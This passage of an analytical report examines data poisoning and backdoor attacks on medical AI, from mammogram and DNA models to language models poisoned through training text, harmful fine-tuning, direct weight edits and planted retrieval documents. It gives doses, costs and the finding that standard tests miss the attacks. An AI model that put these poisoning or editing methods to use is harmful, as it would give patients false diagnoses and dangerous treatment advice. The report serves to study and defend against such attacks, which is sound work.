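The test can even favour the poisoned model. Developers often collect all their images, then set aside a random fifth for testing. If 250 of 10,000 images show cancer but carry the trigger and a false label, about 50 of them will be among the 2,000 test images. A backdoored model gives these 50 the false label and is scored as correct. A clean model would identify the cancer and lose 2.5 percentage points of measured accuracy. Developers can avoid this bias by testing on images from a source that did not contribute to the training data, but those images won't contain the trigger, so the test still won't reveal the backdoor.

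### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

An attacker who plants 250 images controls 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a dataset of one million. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images, the attacker would need 25,000 images to have the same effect on the larger dataset. If it depends on the number of poisoned images, collecting more data gives no protection.

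The strongest evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

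Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted finished models, which is closer to what a hospital or a medical supplier would do. In one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch from English to German in over 80% of attacked cases. This held whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed depended on other settings, and a larger step size in training cut it from 90 to 20.

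Producing gibberish or switching languages is much simpler than missing one kind of tumour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex backdoors may need more data. Further training on clean examples weakened the backdoors, in some cases almost to nothing. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted at the start would survive all the later training a commercial model goes through.

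*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested whether more clean data weakens a backdoor in an image model. The model learned from photographs and their captions, the method behind several medical foundation models. Carlini and Terzis measured the backdoor by how similar the model's representations of two unrelated images became when both carried the trigger. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was equally strong at every dataset size tested, from 50,000 to three million images. With only 75, it held up to one million images but weakened at two and three million.

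Schwarzschild and colleagues did the reverse with a set of small photographs. They kept the share at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. If only the share mattered, success would have stayed level, and if only the number mattered, it should have risen for every attack. Neither happened:

| Study | What stayed fixed | What grew | Result |
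|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, language models | 250 documents | Model size and clean text | Backdoor worked at every size |
| Carlini and Terzis, photographs with captions | 300 images | Dataset, 50,000 to 3 million | Equally strong at every size |
| Carlini and Terzis, photographs with captions | 75 images | Dataset, up to 3 million | Weaker above 1 million |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, clean-label backdoor | 1% share | Dataset, 500 to 50,000 | Success rose from 6% to 92% |
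| Schwarzschild and colleagues, hidden-trigger backdoor | 1% share | Dataset, 500 to 50,000 | Success rose from 26% to 53% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, attack on a single image | 1% share | Dataset, 500 to 50,000 | Success fell from 100% to 26% |

Abtahi and colleagues write that poisoning an image network takes about 200 to 400 images, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million, and they cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The experiments in the 2017 version don't support this. Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and 8,612 traffic-sign images, far fewer than a million, and varied the share of poisoned images rather than the size of the dataset. They reported success with a share of 10%, which for the digits means thousands of images. They also controlled the whole training process and changed its settings when an attack failed, which a radiology technician could not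 do. For vision transformers, Abtahi and colleagues give the same range and cite a 2018 paper, published two years before that design appeared.

Other experiments suggest that no single threshold exists. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports 92% success with only 50 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000, although three defences cut this to between 19% and 27%. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), altering 30 of 4,921 photographs of faces gave a success rate of 95.4%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that several image triggers worked poorly in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and became reliable only at about 5%. Ordinary training practices can matter more than the number or share of poisoned images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues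 normalised the images and randomly flipped and cropped them, as most developers do, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1%.

None of these experiments used medical scans. For image models, they support a weaker claim than the one in the paper by Abtahi and colleagues: once an attacker has planted enough images with a rare trigger, adding clean images may not dilute the effect, but the number needed depends on the attack, the model and the training. Abtahi made this weaker claim in an interview with Karolinska Institutet, saying that success "can depend more on the absolute number" than on the share.

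The share of poisoned images still affects how easily they can be found. If a hospital checks 1,000 randomly chosen images from a dataset of 10,000 that contains 250 poisoned ones, it will see about 25 of them. If the same 250 are in a dataset of one million, it has only a 22% chance of seeing even one. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) also separates the poisoned share of the whole dataset from the poisoned share of one class, which can be far larger. Suppose 500 of 10,000 mammograms show cancer. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images labelled "cancer", they make up a third of that class, and someone may well question where they came from. The same number labelled "no cancer" would make up less than 3% of the healthy class. Poisoned images are therefore harder to notice when the attacker wants cancers to be missed, which is the more dangerous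 aim.

### Failures that pass for ordinary bias

Poisoning can also target a group of patients. In one scenario Abtahi and colleagues constructed, someone with access to a hospital's picture archive adds 250 to 300 images to a million-image dataset so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups. The attacker may not need to add a visible mark to the images, because the model can sometimes recognise the group from the scan. Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues in which AI models recognised patients' race in medical images.

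This kind of attack leaves only a faint trace in the overall test results. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 cancers, 40 of them in the targeted group, and the model finds 90% of cancers in everyone else but only 50% in this group. Overall, it finds 88.4%. With 1,000 cases, chance alone can easily move the result by almost two points, so a drop of 1.6 points would not cause alarm. If the developers report the group separately, however, they will see that the model found only 20 of its 40 cancers instead of the expected 36.

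There is also reason to doubt that 250 images in a million would be enough here. An artificial mark works so well because no clean image contains it. When the target is a group of patients, the dataset also contains correctly labelled scans from that group, and training on these counteracts the false labels. If the model can't distinguish the falsely labelled scans from the group's other scans with disease, the two effects balance when its predicted probability of disease equals the share of correct labels. With 2,000 correct labels and 250 false ones, that share is 89%, and the model would still report most of the disease. With 150 correct labels and 250 false ones, it is 37.5%, and the model would miss a great deal. The effect therefore depends on the share of false labels within the group. The experiments with rare triggers provide little evidence about this case, and Abtahi and colleagues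 report no experiment of their own.

The groups most exposed are therefore those with few scans in the training data. Models already do worse on these groups without any attacker, so doctors who blame ordinary bias for the errors will usually be right. Bias can also last for decades even when anyone can see it. Abtahi and colleagues describe a formula for kidney function with a race correction that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. A doctor cannot find such a bias by reading the parameters of a deep network.

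Investigators would have to examine the training data to tell whether a model performs poorly on a patient group because of too little data or because of poisoning. If the cause is too little data, the group's scans will be few but mostly correctly labelled. Comparing the labels with biopsy results should reveal any false ones that someone has planted. This check would miss clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct, and many hospitals no longer know exactly which scans a supplier used.

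### One hospital among fifty

Hospitals often can't pool their scans, because privacy law restricts what they may share. Federated learning lets them train a model together while the data stays on site. A central server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the changes to the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round:

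θ ← θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δₖ is the update from hospital k, and nₖ / n is that hospital's share of the training cases.

Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 images and an insider at one of them plants 250 images with a trigger. The server gives that hospital's update a weight of one fiftieth when averaging the updates. The other 49 hospitals have never seen the trigger, so their updates don't cancel the small shift it causes, which can add up over many rounds. Every hospital then receives the backdoor along with the shared model. An attacker who controls the hospital's software, and not just some of its images, can also enlarge the update to make up for the averaging. The server may reject a conspicuously large update, so Abtahi and colleagues expect a careful attacker to stay within the normal range, even where the server uses averaging methods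 designed to resist outliers.

The 250 images are 0.025% of the million images in the federation, but 1.25% of the images at the hospital that holds them. A check of 1,000 images there would turn up about a dozen. Because images stay at each hospital to protect patients' privacy, only that hospital can carry out the check, and it has no particular reason to. A pathologist elsewhere who notices that the shared model misses a rare cancer can't tell from the model which hospital's data caused the error. The server could compare the hospitals' updates, but some federations also encrypt these for privacy, so that the server can read only their sum, and many keep no record of old ones.

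Researchers demonstrated attacks on federated training in simulations in 2019 and 2020, so the basic danger is real. The figures for medicine are less certain. Abtahi and colleagues give a success rate of at least 60% for a single malicious participant with 250 poisoned samples, but they cite a 2023 paper on instruction tuning of language models, a different setting.

### How long would it take to notice?

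For each of their eight hypothetical scenarios, Abtahi and colleagues estimated how long routine monitoring would take to find the problem:

| System | What the attacker alters | Estimated time to detection | Abtahi and colleagues' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray model | Images added for retraining | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for treatment advice | Staff feedback used to adjust it | 6–12 months | Medium |
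| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Federated pathology model | One hospital's updates | More than a year | Medium |
| AI note-taking | Visits by people posing as patients | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Records of past allocations | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Records of past crises | More than a year | Low |
| Medical foundation model | The maker's training data | More than a year | Medium |

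These times are expert judgement, not measurements, and elsewhere in the paper the usual range is 6 to 24 months instead of 6 to 12. Abtahi and colleagues reserve "high" confidence for scenarios directly supported by studies relevant to health care, and they give that rating to none of the eight.

In the note-taking scenario, 200 to 500 recruits make ordinary appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which an AI system writes into their records. The health system later retrains its models on those records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. The attack requires no break-in, and privacy law makes it difficult to search for suspicious patterns across patients. But hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for more than a year, and a single insider with access to the training data could plant as many false cases alone.

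The reasoning behind the longer estimates is more convincing. The United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year, and it takes years to see whether recipients lived longer than expected, so a slight bias against one group would take a long time to show up in the statistics. For a cancer screening model, even 6 to 12 months may be too short an estimate, because a missed tumour is usually found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next mammogram, one to three years later.

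## Corrupted data in genetic diagnosis and drug selection

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's score can look at the mammogram again. Judith's BRCA1 gene is about 80,000 letters long, each of them A, C, G or T, and nobody can tell by reading it whether a letter is false. Comparing it with a reference sequence doesn't show which letters are false either, because a typical person's genome differs from the reference at four to five million places, and nearly all of these differences are harmless.

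### How a model scores a variant

Laboratories can classify some genetic variants with fixed rules, without AI. For example, a variant that cuts the BRCA1 protein short usually disables it. Variants that replace a single amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks, with another are harder to classify. Many of these have been found in only one or two families, too few for statistical analysis, so laboratories also use models that predict a variant's effect from the sequence.

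One kind of model learns from millions of natural proteins to predict a hidden amino acid from those around it. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, describe how such a model scores a variant by comparing the normal sequence with the changed one:

score = log P(normal sequence) − log P(changed sequence)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a sequence. Suppose the model gives the normal amino acid at one position a probability of 60% and the new one 0.1%, and nothing else changes. The score is ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.4, which suggests a harmful variant. If the probabilities were 30% and 20%, the score would be only 0.4.

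Another method uses variants already labelled by whether they disable a gene. A DNA model trained on the genomes of many species processes the normal and the changed sequence, and the developer subtracts one set of internal features from the other. A simple classifier then learns which differences go with a disabled gene. The classifier works like the linear model in the previous section, so false labels can corrupt it in the same way.

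A finding that Judith's variant is harmful affects more than her choice of drug. Her doctors may recommend removing her ovaries as a preventive measure, and her relatives can be tested for the same variant. If the variant were wrongly reported as harmless, a sister or daughter would also go unwarned.

Zhan and Moore also tried to corrupt such scores with the fast gradient sign method. For variants linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62, although another analysis in the same paper shows a smaller drop, from 0.78 to 0.73. For variants linked to abnormal heart rhythms, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. The method makes small numerical changes, which are impossible with letters of DNA, so Zhan and Moore changed the numbers into which the model converts the sequence. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* (2025) also reports an attack on a model's internal numbers,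 and that attack mainly shifted the scores of harmless variants. Someone with that much control over the software could overwrite the score directly. An outsider would have to change whole letters in a patient's sequence or alter the model's training data.

### Databases and sequencers as points of entry

DNA models learn from public collections such as GenBank, to which laboratories around the world submit sequences. According to *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), these collections favour volume and broad participation over protection against attack. The paper cites a 2020 search that found more than two million contaminated entries in GenBank, though such contamination can arise without an attacker.

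ClinVar is the main public archive of clinically interpreted variants. A false entry there could mislead a laboratory that looks up Judith's variant or a model trained on the archive. ClinVar names its submitters and shows where they disagree, and an expert panel reviews BRCA1 variants. A lone false claim would therefore stand out if the variant is well known, but not if nobody else has reported it.

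An attacker may not need to get anything into the archive. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, point out that anyone can download an open genomic dataset, modify it and upload the altered copy. A developer who downloads that copy would have to compare it with the original to notice the changes.

Data can also be altered before it reaches any database. Portable sequencers send raw signals to a laptop, which converts them into a genetic sequence, so malicious software on the laptop could write a false one. In *Toward security-aware portable sequencing*, Stillman, Bravo and colleagues (2025) found three security flaws in a portable sequencer, the Oxford Nanopore MinION, and its software. One flaw let a stranger on the same network start and stop sequencing runs and redirect the output. The manufacturer has since dealt with the flaws, and the researchers knew of no real attack that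 had used them.

### Backdoors in DNA models

Koilakos and colleagues tested whether poisoned sequences could plant a backdoor in models that continue a DNA sequence, as language models continue text. They trained two kinds of model from scratch. One was a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters, which processed DNA one letter at a time and was trained on DNA from organisms ranging from bacteria to animals. The other, from the GENERator family, had 800 million parameters and processed DNA in blocks of six letters.

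For each poisoned example, the researchers took a real stretch of DNA, inserted a short trigger and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed sequence. They tried three triggers. One was a version of the TATA box, a pattern that helps cells find where to start reading a gene. Another was a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA in the cell. The last was a nullomer, a sequence absent from all the training genomes.

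Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed like clean ones. With it, most of them stopped producing plausible DNA and wrote the planted sequence. The researchers saw no such effect while poisoned examples made up less than about 0.35% of those the model had processed. By about 1%, five of the six combinations of trigger and model worked more than 90% of the time:

| Trigger | Evo 2 | GENERator |
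|---|---|---|
| CTCF site | Over 80% success at about 0.6% poison, 100% at 0.69% | Over 80% at about 0.55%, over 95% from 0.85% |
| Nullomer | Over 80% at about 0.69%, over 95% by 1% | Over 80% at about 0.80%, over 95% by 1% |
| TATA box | 76% at 0.63%, over 92% from 0.76% | No effect, even at 2% |

The TATA box failed as a trigger in GENERator because the model reads DNA in six-letter blocks, and the trigger's last block is the third most common of the 4,096 possible. During training, this block appeared about 31 million times in ordinary DNA and about 27,000 times in poisoned examples, a ratio of roughly 1,150 to 1. For the last blocks of the other two triggers, the ratio was about 250 to 1 or less. Nearly every clean gene contained the TATA box's last block, and each occurrence trained the model to predict what normally follows it. The backdoor in the mammogram example survived because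 no clean image contained the mark. Koilakos and colleagues compare using the TATA box to choosing the word "the" as a trigger in English.

Successful backdoors also responded to imperfect copies of the trigger. With one letter changed, the CTCF trigger still worked in 40% of cases in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator. Similar sites occur naturally, so a patient's own DNA could in principle activate the backdoor without anyone tampering with the sample.

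Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental conditions favoured the attacker. They concentrated the poison towards the end of training, leaving the model little time to unlearn it, whereas someone who uploads false sequences to GenBank can't choose when in training a developer will use them. They also measured the doses at successive points in the same training run, so higher doses came with more training. In the Evo 2 run, 1% was about 29,000 examples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to poison the language models tested by Souly and colleagues.

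The poisoned DNA was also easier to detect than the argument about unreadable sequences suggests. With the TATA and CTCF triggers, the planted sequence was a run of about a thousand As, which a simple filter would find. The experiments show that a backdoor can work in a DNA model, but writing a run of As is not a diagnosis, and the experiments did not test whether a backdoor could change the score of a patient's variant.

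Koilakos and colleagues also attacked fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a published model. They took a version of Evo 2 with about 7 billion parameters and trained a small set of added parameters on 50,000 sequences around variants from ClinVar. The trigger produced the planted run of As in 11.8% of trials with 860 poisoned sequences (1.7% of the total) and in 76.0% with 1,720 (3.4%). The model never produced the run on ordinary DNA without the trigger, at any poisoning level tested.

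### False labels for BRCA1 variants

The experiment closest to Judith's test altered no DNA. Koilakos and colleagues used 3,644 single-letter variants of BRCA1 whose effects another team had measured in the laboratory and published in 2018. Of these, 823 disabled the gene and 2,821 left it working. The large Evo 2 model turned each variant into features, and a simple classifier learned from the labelled features to tell the two groups apart.

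The researchers then reversed some of the labels in one region of the gene, called BRCT, and left the labels in the rest of the gene correct. They always scored the classifier against the true labels:

| BRCT labels reversed | Share of all labels | AUROC in the BRCT region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.849 |
| 174 | 5% | 0.826 |
| 347 | 10% | 0.817 |
| 694 | 19% | 0.793 |
| 1,042 | 29% | 0.732 |
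| 1,389 | 38% | 0.576 |
| All 1,736 | 48% | 0.415 |

With every BRCT label reversed, AUROC in another important region, RING, fell only from 0.849 to 0.791.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.415 means that it ranks a harmful BRCT variant above a harmless one only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Koilakos and colleagues write that a doctor would receive "confidently wrong guidance", but their results look less extreme. A complete reversal would have given an AUROC of 0.151 (1 minus 0.849). The classifier's probabilities for BRCT variants also clustered around 30% to 40%, whereas a confident classifier's would have been near 0% or 100%. The correct labels from the rest of the gene probably kept it from fully learning the opposite rule.

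A useless score can harm a patient as much as a reversed one. If Judith had a harmful BRCT variant, the clean classifier would probably have estimated a nearly 100% chance that it disables the gene. The corrupted classifier might estimate 35%, about the same as for a harmless variant, and the score would give the laboratory no reason to look further.

This was a very large attack, however. Reversing 174 labels lowered AUROC by only 0.023, and the researchers had to corrupt well over a third of the dataset to push it below 0.5. A developer without the true labels could still notice damage on that scale, but only by testing the BRCT region separately. There, an AUROC of 0.415 against the true labels becomes 0.585 against the fully reversed ones, so the classifier would look barely better than chance. Across the whole gene, AUROC against the true labels fell from 0.886 to 0.661, and Koilakos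 and colleagues suggest a developer might blame noisy data for such a result.

### What a clinical laboratory would catch

A clinical laboratory should not classify a variant from such a score alone. Laboratories in many countries follow guidelines, published by American geneticists in 2015, that combine predictions with other evidence, such as how common the variant is in the population, whether relatives with cancer carry it and what effects it has in laboratory tests.

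Sean Tavtigian and colleagues translated these guidelines into odds in 2018. A variant starts with a 10% probability of being harmful. Strong evidence multiplies the odds by 18.7, moderate evidence by 4.33 and supporting evidence by 2.08. The 2015 guidelines treat a computer prediction as supporting evidence. Evidence that the variant is harmless divides the odds instead.

If data from Judith's relatives counts as strong evidence that her variant is harmful and another finding counts as moderate evidence, a correct prediction brings the probability of harm to 95%, while a false prediction of "harmless" brings it to 81%. The threshold for "likely harmful" is 90%, so the false prediction would lead the laboratory to report a variant of uncertain significance. Doctors generally don't base treatment or the testing of relatives on such a result. Expert review and family data therefore limit the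 damage from a corrupted prediction, but they don't always prevent it. Since 2022, recommendations have also let some well-tested prediction tools count as more than supporting evidence, which gives a false prediction more influence.

This protection is weaker when several pieces of evidence share a source. Laboratories can use published measurements, such as those from the BRCA1 experiment, directly as experimental evidence. Someone who corrupted a widely used copy of that dataset might mislead a laboratory twice, through the measurements themselves and through a model trained on them.

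### Tests of gene activity

Other tests measure how active genes are. For example, some breast cancer patients have 21 genes in their tumour tested to help decide whether they need chemotherapy. Gene activity is recorded as a list of numbers, so an attacker can change it slightly, as they can with the pixels in an image.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi trained classifiers to distinguish tumour samples from normal ones by gene activity, using 18,673 samples. White-box attacks cut the accuracy of three neural networks to between 0.1% and 18.6%. But these attacks could change each value by up to a quarter of its range, about 60 times the limit that Joel and colleagues set for mammograms. Two standard black-box attacks left every classifier at least 97% accurate.

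As with pathology slides, some designs resist attacks better than others. In *adverSCarial*, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) attacked five classifiers that identify cell types from the gene activity of single cells. Raising one gene to a high but realistic level made one classifier mistake a group of immune cells for cells that line blood vessels. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, resisted all single-gene attacks. In cells from a breast cancer that had spread to the liver, small changes to 28 genes made another classifier label a group of immune cells as malignant.

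Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, planted a backdoor in scGPT, a foundation model for single-cell data. They poisoned 5% of the pancreas cells in the dataset they used to adapt the model. The attack had a 97.6% success rate, while accuracy on clean cells fell only from 96.8% to 96.2%. Their attacks on two other models had a 100% success rate.

Training on attacked examples may work better here than it did for scans. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Sadria, Layton and Bader, 2023) used it to raise a cell classifier's accuracy under attack from as low as 30% to almost 100%, though with simulated data. These studies all used research classifiers, and none attacked a test that decides a patient's treatment.

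### Risk scores and drug doses

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk by adding up many common variants, most of which have a tiny effect:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ

Here g is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the variant's weight, which comes from large population studies. *The Polygenic Risk Score Knowledge Base offers a centralized online repository* describes an online calculator that draws on more than 250,000 associations in an open catalogue of such studies.

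Published attacks on these scores appear to concern privacy. For instance, *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* (Paige, Bell and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can sometimes recover study participants' genetic variants from published scoring models. There seems to be no published experiment on manipulating a score, but the effect is easy to calculate from the formula. Suppose Judith has two copies of a variant with a weight of 0.2, which is large for a common variant. Together they add 0.4 to her score. Reversing the sign of that weight would lower her score by 0.8. In a score that adds up logarithms of odds, this would cut her estimated odds of disease by more than half. Most weights are far smaller, so an attacker would have to change many of them for the same effect.

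The most detailed evidence on drug treatment concerns the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, and the right dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned models that predict the dose from these genes and other patient data. In one type of model, the recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients when poisoned records made up 20% of the training data, and by at least 75% for half of the patients when they made up 8%.

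Few attackers could supply a fifth of a dataset. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) tested the effect of adding 2% of false records to a warfarin dataset, a more realistic amount because the dataset's 59 contributors had each supplied 1.7% of it on average. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller set of similar data. Across seven models, the median error rose from 8.5 to 11.1 milligrams a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose was acceptable, meaning within 20% of the right one, fell by a median of 21%. Doctors adjust warfarin after regular blood tests, so a wrong prediction would be most dangerous in the first weeks.

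Such a small share can have a large effect because many of these models minimise squared errors, which gives extreme values a lot of influence. The simplest such model ignores the patient's details and always predicts the average dose. If the true average is 30 milligrams a week and 2% of the records are falsely changed to 300, the average rises to 35.4, while the median hardly moves. Huber regression, a method that gives less weight to extreme values, was barely affected in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, although Jagielski and colleagues had found it unreliable against their own attacks.

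Both teams undid nearly all the damage by repeatedly removing the records that fitted the model worst. Removing too many also discards genuine patient records, and Müller and colleagues found that this makes predictions worse again. The worst-fitting records may include those of patients with rare variants who need an unusual dose.

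## False medical knowledge in language models

The language model that drafts Judith's treatment plan needs knowledge that isn't in her records, such as when a PARP inhibitor helps and which drugs are dangerous to combine with it. Most of this knowledge comes from the text its developer trained it on. A supplier or hospital may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of medical examples. Many medical systems also search a collection of guidelines and papers whenever a doctor asks a question, and pass the closest matches to the model. An attacker can introduce a false claim at any of these points.

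### False claims in training text

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each prediction, training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. If nothing else distinguishes false passages from correct ones, the model's probability for the false version settles near the share of passages that contain it, as with the falsely labelled scans of one patient group. If an attacker publishes 2,000 articles with a false claim about a common drug, and 200,000 genuine passages give the correct fact, that probability is about 1%. If the drug is new and only 500 passages give the correct fact, it is 80%. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents differ because no genuine text contradicted what their models learned about the trigger.

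In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. Its 22 sources range from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of research papers, to film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt company Enron. The study's supplement classes seven of these sources as vulnerable because they accept text from the public without expert review. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web.

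The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false articles on some of the topics and kept the others for comparison. For each field they generated 50,000 articles for less than $100. They then trained six models with 1.3 billion parameters, taking 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens from false articles in one field. Reviewers read the models' completions of short phrases. The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and, according to the technology site TechSpot, on other medical topics too.

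The researchers next looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would cause harm, using false articles about vaccines and a model with 4 billion parameters. They found a significant effect when they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a passage from the study saying that harmful content rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information. The 4.8% is therefore probably in percentage points, since a relative increase of 4.8% would be about a third of a point, too small to detect in a few hundred passages.

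More than 90% of the model's answers were still free of the misinformation, so Tangermann's headline goes too far in describing the whole model as "compromised". But an error rate of 7% is serious for a system that advises thousands of patients, and five standard medical tests did not reveal it, since the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. As with poisoned image models, few test questions would touch on the attacker's target. Models this small also tend to score only a little above guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

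Alber and colleagues tried three remedies on the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They instructed a model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The researchers note that, unlike developers of commercial chatbots, they had not trained their models to follow instructions or use supplied documents. The first two remedies might therefore work better on a chatbot. A separate program that checks answers against a database of medical facts was more successful.

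It is uncertain how far these results apply to today's much larger models. Alber and colleagues calculated that the same attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They scaled up the 0.001% share and assumed, without testing, that a larger model would respond in the same way. Their calculation also leaves out developers' filtering of web text and the later stages of training. Few researchers outside AI companies could afford to repeat the experiment on a leading model, because they would have to train one from scratch.

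### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs far less text than the original training, so a single contributor can supply a much larger share of the text. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmful text. They took patient notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of anonymised hospital records. For each note, they generated both a normal answer and a harmful one about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination or suggested dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary scans.

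The researchers then fine-tuned several models on one kind of answer or the other. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the rate after fine-tuning on normal answers and the second is the rate after fine-tuning on harmful ones:

| Model | Recommended vaccination | Suggested a dangerous drug combination | Recommended an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
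| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |

These models appear to have been fine-tuned only on bad advice, so it is unsurprising that they give bad advice. When Yang, Jin and colleagues mixed harmful answers with harmless ones, the harm grew with the share of harmful answers. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. They conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples. A record clerk who adds a few false entries to a hospital's fine-tuning data would therefore achieve little by this method, but a supplier that controls the whole dataset could carry out the attack, as could someone who publishes a ready-made "medical" version of an open model.

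More worryingly, the tests a buyer might run could miss the poisoning. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the GPT-4o version that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, while the clean version scored 80.8%. Yang, Jin and colleagues describe the scores of poisoned and clean models as being at the same level, which slightly overstates their similarity. The same poisoned version scored 6.5 points lower than the clean one on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, and the version that discouraged vaccination scored 3.7 points lower on another exam. Both drops are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a buyer would need a clean copy to notice them, as with the backdoored traffic-sign network.

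The newest model in the study, Llama 3.3 (December 2024), was easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models, so there is little reason to assume that later models resist harmful fine-tuning simply because they are more capable.

### Edits to a finished model

Someone who has a copy of a model can also change its parameters directly. This isn't data manipulation, because the attacker alters the model, not its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. The effect on a patient could still be the same, and the method shows how a model can contain one false fact and otherwise work normally.

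Some layers of a language model work rather like a lookup table. When the model processes a phrase such as "insulin treats", the earlier layers produce a list of numbers, k. The layer multiplies it by a table of parameters, W, and the result steers the model towards "high blood sugar". To steer it towards a false answer, represented by v*, an attacker can change the table. In simplified form:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

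With the new table, W′k equals v*, so the phrase leads to the false answer. If another phrase's list of numbers has a dot product of zero with k, the added term is zero and that phrase's answer stays the same.

Han and colleagues used a method of this kind to insert 1,025 false biomedical statements by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters. The model then assigned the false statements a much higher probability, even when the researchers reworded the prompt, while a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text did not change. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, they inserted false statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the model changed its answers to 36% of the questions.

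These were small, open models from 2024 and earlier. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet has no copy that an outsider could edit, although the company's own staff could edit the model. The danger is greater for hospitals that download open models to keep patient data on site, because they depend on whoever uploaded the file.

### Planted documents

Retrieval poisoning means planting false documents in a collection that a model searches before it answers. The attack doesn't require retraining the model, so a false guideline added to a hospital's document library in the morning could influence an answer that afternoon.

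The search usually works by converting each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Documents on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The system does the same with the doctor's question and ranks the documents by how closely their embeddings match it:

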